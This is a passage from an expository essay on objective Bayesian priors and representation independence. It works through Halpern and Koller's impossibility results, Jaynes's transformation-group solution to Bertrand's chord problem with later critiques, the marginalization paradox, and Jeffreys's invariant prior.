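Halpern and Koller first tried to define invariance by requiring that a link between two vocabularies make no difference if it adds nothing to what is known in the original one. Suppose $K$ is about one set of possibilities, $X$, and $\psi$ connects $X$ to another set, $Y$. The link $\psi$ is conservative over $K$ if $K$ and $\psi$ together entail nothing about $X$ that $K$ does not entail alone. One example is "something is colourful if and only if it is red, blue or green". A procedure is robust if adding a conservative link never changes its conclusions about $X$.

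This sounds hard to object to, but Halpern and Koller prove that every robust procedure is "essentially entailment". That is, for any proposition $S$,

$$\text{if } K \mathrel{|\!\sim} \alpha < \Pr(S) < \beta, \ \text{ then } \ K \models \alpha \le \Pr(S) \le \beta .$$

A fully invariant procedure can exclude the endpoints of a range that logic already guarantees, but it can't narrow the range any further. The proof assumes only that the procedure accepts simple knowledge bases and combinations of them.

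To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose that the probability of $S$ is at least 0.5, and a robust procedure infers that it is more than 0.6. Take twelve separate copies of the problem, with propositions $S_1$ to $S_{12}$, each with a probability of at least 0.5. Now suppose that seven of twelve people are picked for a panel, and let $S_i$ be true if and only if person $i$ is picked and turns up.

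These links add nothing to what is known about any one of the propositions. For example, person 1 could be certain to be picked and have any chance from 0.5 to 1 of turning up. The other eleven would then fill six places, so each could have a 6/11 chance of being picked and, if picked, an 11/12 chance of turning up, which gives each of their propositions a probability of exactly 0.5. The links therefore allow $S_1$ any probability from 0.5 to 1, and the same goes for the others.

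By robustness, the procedure must still conclude that each $S_i$ has a probability of more than 0.6, so each person is picked with a probability of more than 0.6. The expected number of people picked is then more than 12 × 0.6 = 7.2, but the panel has only seven places. The general proof uses a panel of $d$ people from $n$. Some choice of $d$ and $n$ produces the same contradiction, however small the gap between what is logically guaranteed and what the procedure concludes.

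### The same probability for every colour

Halpern and Koller's other definition works directly with translations. They call a mapping $f$ from the events of one description to those of another an embedding, and their faithful embeddings are the faithful translations defined earlier. Let $f^*(K)$ be the knowledge base $K$ with every event $S$ replaced by $f(S)$. A procedure is representation independent if, for every faithful embedding,

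$$K \mathrel{|\!\sim} \theta \quad \text{if and only if} \quad f^*(K) \mathrel{|\!\sim} f^*(\theta).$$

Halpern and Koller regard this as essentially the criterion that Salmon proposed in 1961. Under mild assumptions, every robust procedure is representation independent, but not every representation-independent procedure is robust.

Even so, a short argument shows how strong it is. Suppose that nobody knows anything about an object, and a procedure gives "colourful" a probability $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1. Translating "colourful" as "red" is faithful, so "red" must also have probability $\alpha$. By the same reasoning, so must "blue" and "green". But translating "colourful" as "red or blue or green" is faithful too, so the disjunction must have probability $\alpha$ as well. If the colours exclude one another, the probabilities of the three add up to that of the disjunction, so

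$$\alpha + \alpha + \alpha = \alpha ,$$

which is possible only if $\alpha = 0$.

Letting an object have several colours at once does not help. Three propositions can have the same probability as their disjunction only if, with probability 1, they are all true or all false, so "red and not blue" would have probability 0. But "colourful" can be faithfully translated as "red and not blue", which must therefore have probability $\alpha$.

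The logician Jeff Paris used a similar argument in 1994. His atomicity principle requires a conclusion to stay the same when a formula in a new vocabulary replaces a simple proposition, and he proved that no procedure that always picks a single distribution satisfies it. *Invariant Equivocation* (2016) describes a related failure. Giving a credence of 1/2 to every sentence that is neither a logical truth nor a contradiction would avoid choosing a partition, but with three states, the credences in the states would add up to 3/2 instead of 1.

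The colour argument also rules out most of the ranges that a procedure might give, instead of a number, to avoid Paris's result. Suppose a procedure concludes only that the probability of "colourful" is at least 0.1. Divide the possibilities into eleven shades that exclude one another. "Colourful" can be faithfully translated as any one of them, so each shade must have a probability of at least 0.1, and the total is at least 1.1, which is impossible. An upper limit below 1 also fails, because it puts a positive lower limit on "not colourful".

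Halpern and Koller generalise this to any knowledge base that states only what is certainly true. For such a knowledge base, every representation-independent procedure is essentially entailment. A proposition has probability 1 if the facts guarantee it and 0 if they exclude it. Otherwise, the procedure can conclude only that the probability lies between 0 and 1.

This also applies to statistics, because in a language that can count things, "90% of birds fly" is a plain fact about the proportion of birds that fly. Suppose we know this fact and that Tweety is a bird. It does not logically follow that Tweety flies, or that he doesn't, so a representation-independent procedure cannot conclude that he probably flies, which seems to make it of little use.

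### Exceptions that don't help much

The theorem about certain facts does not extend to all knowledge bases, and Halpern and Koller construct two procedures to show what remains possible. Beyond what the knowledge base entails, the first concludes only that every proposition the facts leave open has a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The second adds a single rule, which applies when the knowledge base consists only of the statement that some event has a probability of at least 1/4, and concludes that the probability is at least 1/3. This rule is representation independent because a translation can change the event but not the number 1/4. Nobody should adopt it, though, because better evidence can weaken its conclusion. If the event's probability is instead known to be at least 0.26, the rule no longer applies and the lower limit drops from 1/3 to 0.26.

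A rule of this kind nevertheless disproved one of Halpern and Koller's own claims. They stated in 1995 that a representation-independent procedure that also met a minimal condition about ignoring irrelevant information would be essentially entailment for every knowledge base. Jaeger refuted this in 1996. Halpern and Koller withdrew the claim and noted that the result seems to need the full strength of robustness. The abstract of their published article still contains a sentence close to the old claim, so people who read only the abstract may think the theorem is stronger than it is.

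Jaeger's more useful contribution was the repair that merges states the constraints do not distinguish. It also works when neither description refines the other. Suppose a proposition is constrained to have probability at most 0.9, and one person writes it as "$A_1$ or $A_2$" while another writes it as "$B_1$ and $B_2$". Maximum entropy gives it probability 3/4 in the first description and 1/4 in the second, while the repaired rule gives 1/2 in both.

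The repaired rule satisfies some of the principles that made maximum entropy attractive. For instance, information about an unrelated topic does not affect its answers. But it violates the principle Paris and Vencovská call obstinacy, that learning something you had already concluded should not change your mind.

In the Mars example, suppose we know only that the probability of life is at most 0.9. The repaired rule gives life probability 1/2, so the probability of plant life is at most 1/2. Now suppose someone reports this upper bound on plant life as a constraint. The constraints then distinguish three cases, "plant life", "only animal life" and "no life", and spreading credence evenly over them satisfies both constraints. The probability of life rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the report only confirmed what the rule had already implied. The repaired rule therefore depends on which constraints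 people happen to mention, although it no longer depends on the vocabulary.

### Independence by default

People usually assume that unrelated matters are independent unless they have some reason to think otherwise. Halpern and Koller state a minimal version of this assumption. If $K$ concerns only one topic, $S$ belongs to that topic and $T$ belongs to another, then

$$K \mathrel{|\!\sim} \Pr(S \text{ and } T) = \Pr(S) \times \Pr(T).$$

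They prove that no representation-independent procedure can satisfy this condition.

To see why, suppose that a coin lands heads with a probability $p$ between 1/3 and 2/3, and nothing is known about whether it is raining in Lima, which has some probability $r$. Call it a "match" if the coin lands heads and it is raining, or the coin lands tails and it is dry. If the coin and the weather are independent, the probability of a match is

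$$pr + (1-p)(1-r).$$

This is an average of $p$ and $1-p$, weighted by $r$ and $1-r$. Both $p$ and $1-p$ are at least 1/3, so the probability of a match is at least 1/3 whatever $r$ is.

We can translate "heads" as itself and "match" as "the card is a spade", for a card from an ordinary pack. The translation is faithful, because heads and tails can each occur with or without a spade. Invariance then requires the probability of a spade to be at least 1/3. The same argument applies to hearts, diamonds and clubs, since the knowledge about the coin stays the same in each case. The four suits would therefore have a total probability of at least 4/3.

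This argument depends on a stranger translation than the colour argument. "Rain" has to become "heads and a spade, or tails and not a spade", which mixes the coin with the card. Someone who wanted to keep default independence could reasonably deny that this is another way of saying the same thing.

Suppose a procedure learns facts by conditioning on them, and facts about an unrelated topic never change its answers. Then the probability of heads given rain must equal the probability of heads, which makes the two independent. The theorem therefore implies that a procedure that learns by conditioning cannot both ignore irrelevant facts and be representation independent.

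However, default independence is not always worth keeping. *How objective is objective Bayesianism and how Bayesian?* considers an image of $10^{12}$ pixels, each black or white. Giving every possible image the same probability makes the pixels independent, so the image will almost certainly look uniformly grey from a distance. Even if three quarters of the image turn out to be black, the remaining quarter will still almost certainly look grey, so the default stops someone from drawing the obvious conclusion that the rest is probably black too.

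### Rankings instead of probabilities

The contradictions above all come from adding up probabilities, but some systems of default reasoning don't use probabilities. System Z, for example, takes rules such as "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins don't fly", and ranks possible situations by how badly they violate the rules. A bird that doesn't fly and isn't a penguin violates only the general rule. A flying penguin violates a more specific rule, so it ranks as less plausible. It therefore follows in System Z that a penguin doesn't fly, even though it is a bird.

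Heyninck, Booth and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of The Role of Syntax in Inductive Inference*, prove that System Z gives the same answers under every translation that turns each state into one or more new states, provided each new state comes from exactly one old state. These translations are the propositional counterpart of faithful embeddings. The result holds because a disjunction is as plausible as its most plausible member, so replacing "penguin" with a list of penguin species doesn't make penguins any more plausible. Under maximum entropy, by contrast, splitting a state can change its probability.

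An invariant inference rule can still draw conclusions that don't follow logically, provided they are not numerical. But System Z doesn't answer the original question. With no default rules to violate, every situation is equally plausible, so the system concludes nothing about whether an object is colourful.

Its close relative, lexicographic inference, counts how many rules a situation violates. It is invariant under the same translations, but Heyninck and colleagues show that it is sensitive to how people write the rules. Suppose the rules are "lectures start on time" and "lectures are full", and exactly one of these is true of a particular lecture. The rules are equally strong, so nothing follows about which one is true. But if we add "lectures are full lectures", which has the same content as the second rule, a lecture that isn't full violates two rules, while a late lecture violates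 only one. Lexicographic inference now concludes that the lecture is full.

### Choosing which translations count

Halpern and Koller propose requiring invariance only under translations that seem reasonable. A procedure that updates by relative entropy is invariant under a faithful embedding if and only if its priors for the two descriptions match. Their theorem also covers procedures that start from a set of priors for each description, where every prior in either set must match one in the other.

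Maximum entropy starts from the uniform prior alone. If the old description has $n$ states, the new one has $m$, and the embedding sends state $x$ to a set of $|f(x)|$ states, the uniform priors match if and only if

$$\frac{1}{n} = \frac{|f(x)|}{m} \quad \text{for every state } x,$$

Invariance therefore holds if and only if the split is even, meaning that every old state becomes $m/n$ new ones. For example, splitting "colourful" into red and blue and "colourless" into clear and grey leaves the probability of "colourful" at 1/2.

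A person who dislikes this behaviour can choose other priors. Starting from every possible prior gives entailment. Full invariance requires all the priors that avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 for events that are neither impossible nor certain, and starting from these also amounts to entailment. If inference must be invariant under fewer translations, a smaller set of priors is enough, and its conclusions will be stronger.

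But a few translations are enough to lose most conclusions. Suppose we want invariance when "colourful" becomes "red or blue or green", and also when it becomes any one of those colours, where the colours exclude one another. Let $L$ be the lower limit on the probability of "colourful" in the simple vocabulary. The richer vocabulary must then include priors that give the three colours a total probability as close to $L$ as you like, and any such prior gives some colour at most a third of that total. Because "colourful" can also be translated as that colour alone, the simple vocabulary must include priors that give "colourful" a probability of about $L/3$ or less. So $L \le L/3$, which means $L = 0$.

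Halpern and Koller describe the translations in this argument as very natural, but anyone who wants a positive lower limit on the probability of "colourful" must reject at least one of them. Rejecting the translation of "colourful" as "red" seems the best choice because "red" is narrower, but that reason depends on what the words mean, which the formal definition ignores.

The approach does better at preserving default independence. Suppose a description has several separate components, such as the coin and the weather, and the priors are all the distributions that make the components independent. If we know only that heads and rain each have probability 0.8, entailment establishes only that the probability of both is between 0.6 and 0.8. The procedure with independent priors gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

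Halpern and Koller prove that this procedure is invariant under faithful embeddings that translate each component separately, and under reordering of the components. Such an embedding can translate "rain" as "drizzle or downpour" but not as a mixture of coins and cards, so the suits can't produce a contradiction.

The procedure still needs someone to specify the components. The coin and the weather have four joint states, which can be fully described by "heads" and "rain" or by "heads" and "match". Whichever pair a person takes as the components, they will treat its two propositions as independent. Both pairs can be independent only if the probability of rain is 1/2 or the coin is certain to land a particular way. The list of states gives no reason to prefer either pair.

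### Does a vocabulary carry information?

Halpern and Koller concede that their results support the view that representation dependence is justified, because the choice of a representation carries information. They compare it to the bias that every machine learning method needs in order to generalise from examples. On this view, whoever sets up a knowledge base puts some of their opinions into the choice of terms, so it is no surprise if the conclusions reflect them.

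In some cases this is clearly right. Suppose there are two particles, each either excited or not. If the vocabulary has a name for each particle, there are four arrangements, and at least one particle is excited in three of them. If the vocabulary can express only the number of excited particles, there are three possibilities, and at least one particle is excited in two of them. Giving each possibility equal credence makes the probability that at least one particle is excited 3/4 in the first case and 2/3 in the second. The vocabulary with names suits classical particles, which can be told apart, and the vocabulary without names suits bosons, which can't. A physicist who chooses between them is using knowledge about the particles.

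A language may also acquire information about the world without anyone choosing to put it there. Barrett and LaCroix study simple signalling games, in which one agent observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and another acts on it. They argue that a language that evolves this way may come to reflect statistical features of the world, but they warn that these features may be subtle and hard to identify. That makes it difficult to know whether a particular language reflects how often things happen or only which distinctions were useful.

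A harder case for this defence is Halpern and Koller's example of two agents who disagree about the distance to a tree only because they carry different sensors. A defender could treat the sensors as evidence, since the agents' designer presumably chose useful ones. But a temperature sensor is mostly evidence that the designer cared about temperature, and it is hard to see what that has to do with the tree.

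If a vocabulary carries information, people can usually state that information. The physicist can say that the particles are bosons, and the agents can tell each other which sensors they have. The agents then have the same evidence, including the evidence about vocabularies. If the rule still gives them different answers because they write that evidence in different terms, the difference can't come from information that only one of them has.

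## Fixing a prior by symmetry

Halpern and Koller would require invariance only under reasonable changes of description, so someone has to decide which changes are reasonable. Edwin Jaynes thought that the details a problem leaves out often settle this. He started from the idea that a person with the same information about two problems must assign the same probabilities in both. To find a prior, he therefore listed the transformations that turn the problem into an equivalent one and looked for the distribution that all of them leave unchanged. Jaynes proposed this method of transformation groups in *Prior Probabilities* (1968) and applied it to Bertrand's chord in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973).

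Poker is an easy case. The problem doesn't specify the order of the cards before the shuffle, so any reordering of the pack gives an equivalent problem. The probability of a hand therefore can't depend on that order, which makes all hands equally likely. The principle of indifference gives the same answer, but Jaynes thought his method was safer. He distrusted intuitions about which events are equally possible because they can conflict, as Bertrand's chords show. He wanted people to be indifferent between problems instead of events, because anyone can check which details a problem leaves out.

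### A prior for an unknown scale

Suppose that an instrument makes errors of typical size $\sigma$, and that nobody knows even the order of magnitude of $\sigma$. One person works in metres and has a density $f$ for $\sigma$. Another works in a unit $a$ times smaller and has a density $g$. What the first person calls $\sigma$, the second calls $a\sigma$, so if they have the same opinions about the instrument,

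$$g(a\sigma)\,a\,d\sigma = f(\sigma)\,d\sigma .$$

This is only a change of units, and it holds whatever the two people believe. But if each knows equally little about $\sigma$ in their own units, their problems are equivalent, and Jaynes's principle requires $g = f$. Then $a f(a\sigma) = f(\sigma)$ for every positive $a$. Setting $\sigma = 1$ gives $f(a) = f(1)/a$, so

$$f(\sigma) \propto \frac{1}{\sigma}.$$

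This prior gives equal credence to intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio, so $\sigma$ is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. Jeffreys's rule, which derives a prior from the statistical model, gives the same prior here. A similar argument applies to an unknown location, such as the true position of a star along a line. If moving the origin makes no difference to what anyone knows, then $f(\mu + b) = f(\mu)$ for every $b$, so the prior is flat.

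The $1/\sigma$ prior also keeps its form when $\sigma$ is replaced by a power of itself, because $d(\sigma^k)/\sigma^k = k\,d\sigma/\sigma$. This seems to solve van Fraassen's cube factory problem. If the sides range from 1/4 foot to 1 foot, the prior gives a probability of 1/2 that the side is at most 1/2 foot, and the same probability for the equivalent claims about area and volume.

However, van Fraassen's cubes can be as small as you like, and the integral of $1/s$ from 0 to 1 is infinite, so no probability distribution has this form. The stated limit of 1 foot also breaks the symmetry that the derivation relied on. The limit becomes 12 in inches, so the problem no longer has the same form in both units.

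### Priors that do not add up to one

Even without the cubes, the $1/\sigma$ prior has an infinite total, because every tenfold range of values must get the same credence and there are infinitely many such ranges. The total is also infinite whenever the transformations can move a quantity without limit, as shifts along a line can. Rotations avoid this problem because a full turn returns to the starting point.

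Statisticians call a prior improper if its total is infinite, but they often use one anyway. Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior by the probability of the data, and the product usually has a finite total, which they can scale to 1. But improper priors can also lead to a contradiction, now known as the marginalization paradox, which Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek analyzed in full in 1973.

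A small example shows how it works. Two lamps each burn out at a constant rate. The first lamp's rate is $\eta$, about which nobody knows anything, and the second lamp's rate is either $\eta$ or $2\eta$, with equal credence. Let $z$ be the second lamp's lifetime divided by the first's. Anna sees both lifetimes and spreads her credence evenly over all positive values of $\eta$, which is an improper prior. Her odds for $2\eta$ against $\eta$ come to

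$$2\left(\frac{1+z}{1+2z}\right)^3 ,$$

which depends on the lifetimes only through $z$. Ben sees only $z$. The distribution of $z$ doesn't involve $\eta$, so he doesn't need a prior for it, and his odds are

$$2\left(\frac{1+z}{1+2z}\right)^2 .$$

If the lamps last equally long, Anna's credence in the faster rate is 0.37 and Ben's is 0.47, although Anna used only $z$ from the lifetimes. Ben can't fix this by changing his initial odds, because they would have to be $(1+z)/(1+2z)$ to match Anna, and a prior can't depend on the data.

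This can't happen with priors that add up to one. It also doesn't happen here if Anna uses the prior $1/\eta$, as the symmetry argument recommends, because her exponent then drops from 3 to 2. But Wallstrom (2007), in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law*, reports that many of the usual posteriors for problems with several related quantities are inconsistent for the same reason.

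Jaynes disputed the paradox for years. He held that an improper prior has meaning only as the limit of a sequence of proper ones, and that careful use of limits would show that the two statisticians had started with different information. Dawid, Stone and Zidek also accepted that improper priors must be limits. Wallstrom argues that the two sides differed only over which kind of limit to take. Jaynes fixed the data and asked what the conclusions approach as the priors approach the improper one. Stone took the error from using the improper prior in place of each proper one and averaged it over the data expected under that proper prior.

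An example from Stone shows why the choice matters. An observation $x$ is normally distributed with unknown mean $\theta$ and standard deviation 1, and the improper prior on $\theta$ is proportional to $e^{\theta}$. Normal priors with mean $n$ and variance $n$ approach this prior as $n$ grows, and for any fixed $x$ their posteriors approach a normal distribution centred on $x + 1$. But someone whose prior has $n = 10{,}000$ expects $x$ to be within a few hundred of 10,000, and for such values their best estimate of $\theta$ is very close to $x$. The limit Jaynes used is therefore accurate only for data this person would almost never see.

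Wallstrom shows that Stone's kind of limit removes the marginalization paradox, but this limit rarely exists. It exists for shifts and changes of scale, where it supports the flat prior and the $1/\sigma$ prior, but apparently not for the symmetries of many problems with several variables. This also restricts maximum entropy. For a continuous quantity, entropy has to be measured relative to a base distribution, and with no constraints maximum entropy returns that base. Using it to express ignorance therefore requires a prior that already expresses ignorance.

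### Tossing straws at a circle

Bertrand's chord problem avoids improper priors, since every chord has a midpoint inside the circle. Jaynes asked readers to imagine someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. Let the circle have radius 1, and let $G(t)$ be the probability that a straw crossing the circle passes within $t$ of the centre. A chord is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle if it passes within 1/2 of the centre, so the answer to Bertrand's question is $G(1/2)$.

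Bertrand didn't say which way the observer is facing, so the distribution must look the same from every direction. All of Bertrand's solutions have this property, and it doesn't constrain the distribution of chord lengths.

He didn't specify the size of the circle either. Draw a smaller circle of radius $a$ around the same centre. A straw that crosses both circles has the same midpoint in each. To someone who looks only at the smaller circle, the problem is the same as the original, so

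$$\frac{G(at)}{G(a)} = G(t), \qquad\text{which requires}\qquad G(t) = t^q$$

for some positive number $q$. This rules out choosing the ends of the chord evenly around the circumference. If the ends are even on the large circle, the probability of a long chord is 1/3 there but about 0.48 on a concentric circle half the size. What remains is the formula from the cube factory, with an answer of $(1/2)^q$, so scale invariance still allows anything strictly between 0 and 1. An even spread over distance from the centre has $q = 1$, and an even spread over midpoints has $q = 2$.

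Finally, Bertrand didn't say where the circle is. Suppose it moves a short distance $b$ across the floor while the straws stay where they are. If a straw's midpoint was at distance $r$ from the old centre, at an angle $\theta$ to the movement, the straw passes the new centre at distance $|r - b\cos\theta|$. Two people, one looking at each circle, must give the same probability to the same set of straws. The density of the distance, $q r^{q-1}$, must therefore be the same at $r$ as at $|r - b\cos\theta|$, whatever $b$ is. This is possible only if the density is constant, so $q = 1$ and the probability of a long chord is 1/2.

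Translation invariance alone would have been enough to fix the distribution. Jaynes pointed out that if that distribution had not also been scale invariant, no distribution would have met all the requirements, and the problem would have had no solution. He suspected that the wine and water problem has no solution for this reason. In the version he considered, the mixture is at least half wine, and the question is how likely it is to be at least three-quarters wine. He thought the problem leaves so much unspecified that probably no distribution is invariant under every transformation.

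Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested the prediction by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a 5-inch circle drawn on the floor. They sorted 128 successful tosses into ten categories by chord length. The lengths followed the predicted distribution so closely that Jaynes called the chi-squared value, a measure of misfit, "embarrassingly low". The test could easily have contradicted the prediction, because the three classical answers give about 64, 43 and 32 long chords in 128 tosses.

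Jaynes argued that a distribution describing ignorance should match how thrown straws land because any other distribution would give different results on slightly different circles. To produce one of those other distributions, a thrower would need fine control over where the straws land relative to one particular circle, and people who can't reliably hit the circle don't have that control. He accepted that a precise enough machine could produce any distribution.

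### Other ways to pick a chord

The experiment is good evidence about tossed straws, but Bertrand didn't mention straws. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, argues that Jaynes had the logic backwards, because Jaynes's equations describe tossing straws and so, unsurprisingly, tossing straws confirmed them. Drory applies the same three symmetries to other procedures and derives Bertrand's other answers.

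For instance, we could throw a dart at the circle and draw the chord that has the dart at its midpoint. If the circle then moves, the dart stays fixed and the chord changes, whereas with a thrown straw, the straw stays fixed and the midpoint changes. Invariance now requires equal areas of floor to have equal probabilities, so the midpoints are spread evenly over the circle and the answer is 1/4.

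Drory's next procedure meets the possible objection that a dart picks a point, while a straw picks a chord directly. A pointed stick is balanced upright on the circumference and released, and it marks a chord if it falls across the circle. The only movements of the circle that make sense here are those that keep the point of release on the circumference, which amount to rotations about that point. Invariance under these rotations makes every direction of fall equally likely, so the answer is 1/3.

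| Procedure | What stays fixed when the circle moves | Probability of a long chord |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a straw | the line of the straw | 1/2 |
| Throw a dart to mark the midpoint | the midpoint | 1/4 |
| Release a stick on the circumference | the point of release | 1/3 |

Drory also tested this, with more trials than Jaynes because a slight tilt of the stick can bias the result. The stick fell across the circle in 363 of 700 releases, and 123 of those chords were long. That proportion, 0.339, is close to 1/3 and far from 1/2.

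I don't think Jaynes has a good answer to this. He wrote that picturing the problem as tossing straws "presumably" does it no violence, and his solution rests mostly on that assumption. Bertrand also left out the method of choosing the chord, so by Jaynes's own rule the answer should not depend on it, but it does. Bertrand's problem would then be overdetermined in the same way as the wine and water problem.

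Drory still finds the method useful once the procedure is known. With tossed straws, for example, it's hard to see which quantity to be indifferent about, because the thrower doesn't choose the midpoint or the ends. It's easier to see that sliding the circle shouldn't matter, and the distribution follows from that.

Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, reaches a similar conclusion from formal logic. His system gives the principle of indifference an exact meaning. If swapping some of the names in a problem leaves everything known about it unchanged, the probabilities must also stay the same. To state Bertrand's problem, he assumes a disc of unspecified size and position, an inscribed triangle, a chord and a set of names for the regions of the disc. Rotating the names changes nothing that is known, so the distribution of the chord's midpoint must be the same in every direction.

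Swanson proves that the principle requires nothing more, and that it allows any answer $p$ from 0 to 1. The proof assigns a total credence of $p$ to midpoints in the inner disc of radius 1/2 and the rest to the ring outside it, spreading each part evenly around the centre. Rotation never moves a midpoint between the disc and the ring, so it places no constraint on $p$.

These distributions describe the chord only relative to its own disc, so the disc's size and position don't affect them. Not knowing where the circle is therefore isn't enough to get Jaynes's answer. Jaynes also needs to assume that the same straws make chords on neighbouring circles, which is true of straws but not part of Bertrand's question.

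In Swanson's system, merely introducing a new name can also change the answer. Suppose that all anyone knows about a number $c$ is that it lies between 0 and 1. The principle then places no restriction on its distribution. If someone introduces the name $d$ for $1 - c$, the two names become interchangeable, and the distribution of $c$ must be symmetric about 1/2. If $d$ instead names $f(c)$, where $f$ is its own inverse and swaps the range from 0 to 1/3 with the range from 1/3 to 1, then $c$ has a probability of 1/2 of being at most 1/3. Swanson's explanation is that the definition changes the problem, because nobody can now tell which number was the original. That's consistent, but it makes the principle sensitive to definitions that most people would regard as mere shorthand.

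### Averaging over every way of tossing

If nobody knows how the chord is chosen, we could apply indifference to the ways of choosing it too. *Solving the hard problem of Bertrand's paradox* (Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2014) splits the question in two. The "easy" problem is to say what is being thrown, such as a stick, two pebbles that mark the ends of the chord, or one pebble that marks its midpoint. The "hard" problem is to say what "at random" means once that is settled, and their answer is to average over all the possible ways of throwing it.

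For a stick, they describe each way of throwing by a probability distribution over the stick's distance from the bottom of the circle, measured at right angles to the stick. This distance runs from 0 to 2, and the chord is long if it lies between 1/2 and 3/2. They cut the range into $n$ equal cells. In a simple way of throwing, the stick is equally likely to land in each of certain cells and never lands in the others. With four cells there are 15 such patterns, and the chord is long if the stick lands in one of the middle two. The probability of a long chord is 0 if only the first cell is allowed, 2/3 if the first three are, and 1 if only the middle two are. The average over all 15 patterns is 1/2, and it remains 1/2 as the cells get smaller.

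The same procedure gives 1/3 for two pebbles and 1/4 for one. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi see no paradox, because the three answers are to different questions. If someone first picks one of the three processes at random, the answer is the average, 13/36.

Shackel (2024) rejects this proposal in a chapter of *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*. Two of his objections matter most. The first is that averaging over ways of throwing requires a probability distribution over those ways, and infinitely many candidates give different answers. The paradox therefore recurs in the choice of distribution, and averaging over distributions would only raise it again. The second is that the average depends on how the chords are labelled. It is 1/2 if they are described by their distance from the centre and 1/3 if they are described by their endpoints.

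In *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) answers the first objection, accepts the mathematical core of the second, and repairs a gap that Shackel had found in the original proof. To address the threatened regress, he shows that the choice of distribution over ways of throwing doesn't matter, as long as swapping cells of equal length leaves the distribution unchanged. Under any such distribution, cells of equal length have the same average probability, so the average is always uniform and the answer for the stick is always 1/2.

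The method does less averaging than its name suggests, though. Sassoli de Bianchi cites a result from his companion paper, *Are quantum measurements universal?* (2026), about ways of throwing that never give a single exact position a positive probability. The only distribution over these ways of throwing that treats equal cells alike puts all its weight on the even spread, which leaves nothing to average. Any other distribution that treats equal cells alike must include throwers who have a positive probability of landing the stick in one exact position.

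His theorem on the second objection is more important. It shows that no probability distribution on the range from 0 to 2 stays the same under both every swap of equal cells and every rearrangement that stretches some parts and squeezes others. To stay the same under the swaps, the distribution must be even, so the part from 0 to 1 has a probability of 1/2. One rearrangement squeezes that part into the part from 0 to 1/2 and stretches the part from 1 to 2 to fill the rest. If the distribution stayed the same under this rearrangement, the part from 0 to 1/2 would have a probability of 1/2, but an even distribution gives it only 1/4.

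This is a continuous counterpart of Halpern and Koller's argument about colours. A person who treats every way of dividing up the possibilities as equally good ends up with no probabilities.

Sassoli de Bianchi concludes that the notion of equal size must come from the physical set-up. For sets of straight lines on a floor, only one measure, up to a constant factor, is unaffected by sliding and turning the lines. This measure is even over distance and direction, so his answer for the stick agrees with Jaynes's. For two independent pebbles on the circumference, the measure unaffected by rotating each one separately is even over the ends of the chord.

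This explains where the different answers come from, but only if the set-up includes both what the object is and how it reaches the floor. Drory's falling stick is as straight as a tossed one, but it gives 1/3. Many unknown quantities have no helpful set-up of this kind. Moving or rotating a cube changes neither its side length nor its volume, so the symmetries that settle the answer for lines give no reason to spread credence evenly over one rather than the other.

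## Fixing a prior from the statistical model

When no symmetry settles which scale to use, the statistical model can often supply one. Anyone who collects data about a quantity already needs such a model, which gives the probability of each possible observation for each value the quantity might have. In *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems* (1946), the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed making the prior proportional to the square root of the model's Fisher information.

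### Jeffreys's rule

Let $p(x \mid \theta)$ be the probability of observing $x$ if the unknown quantity has the value $\theta$. The Fisher information at $\theta$ is

$$I(\theta) = E\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p(x \mid \theta)\right)^2\right],$$

where $E$ is the average over the observations that $\theta$ would produce. It measures how quickly the probabilities of the observations change as $\theta$ changes. Where it is large, even a slightly different $\theta$ would make noticeably different data likely. Where it is close to zero, the data can hardly distinguish neighbouring values. Jeffreys's rule is

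$$\pi(\theta) \propto \sqrt{I(\theta)} .$$

Suppose that one person works with $\theta$ and another with $\phi$, a smooth one-to-one function of $\theta$ such as its logarithm. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{d\theta}{d\phi}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad I(\phi) = I(\theta)\left(\frac{d\theta}{d\phi}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{I(\phi)}\,|d\phi| = \sqrt{I(\theta)}\,|d\theta| .$$

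If two people each apply the rule on their own scale, without knowing the other's, they give the same credence to the same small range of possibilities, and therefore to every larger range. The principle of indifference does not guarantee this agreement.

Kass and Wasserman (1996) point out in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* that other rules are also invariant. For a coin, we could multiply $\sqrt{I(\theta)}$ by one plus the entropy of a single toss. The entropy is the same whether we label the coin by $\theta$ or by $\phi$, so the new prior is invariant too. Jeffreys's rule therefore needs some further justification.

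### A coin of unknown bias

Let $\theta$ be the chance that a coin lands heads. The derivative of $\log p$ is $1/\theta$ after heads and $-1/(1-\theta)$ after tails, so for one toss

$$I(\theta) = \theta\cdot\frac{1}{\theta^2} + (1-\theta)\cdot\frac{1}{(1-\theta)^2} = \frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}, \qquad \pi(\theta) \propto \theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}.$$

A fixed number of tosses $n$ multiplies the information by $n$ and leaves the prior as it was.

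This prior is uniform on the scale $\phi = \arcsin\sqrt{\theta}$, which runs from 0 to $\pi/2$, because $d\phi/d\theta = \tfrac12\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$. The credence that $\theta$ is at most $t$ is therefore $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{t}$. For $t = 1/4$ this is 1/3, compared with 1/4 under a uniform prior on $\theta$.

The new scale stretches the ends of the range, where coins are easier to tell apart. The step from 0.01 to 0.02 is about four times as long as the step from 0.50 to 0.51, and gets about four times the credence. It would take roughly 17 times as many tosses to distinguish a 0.50 coin from a 0.51 coin as to distinguish a 0.01 coin from a 0.02 coin with the same reliability.

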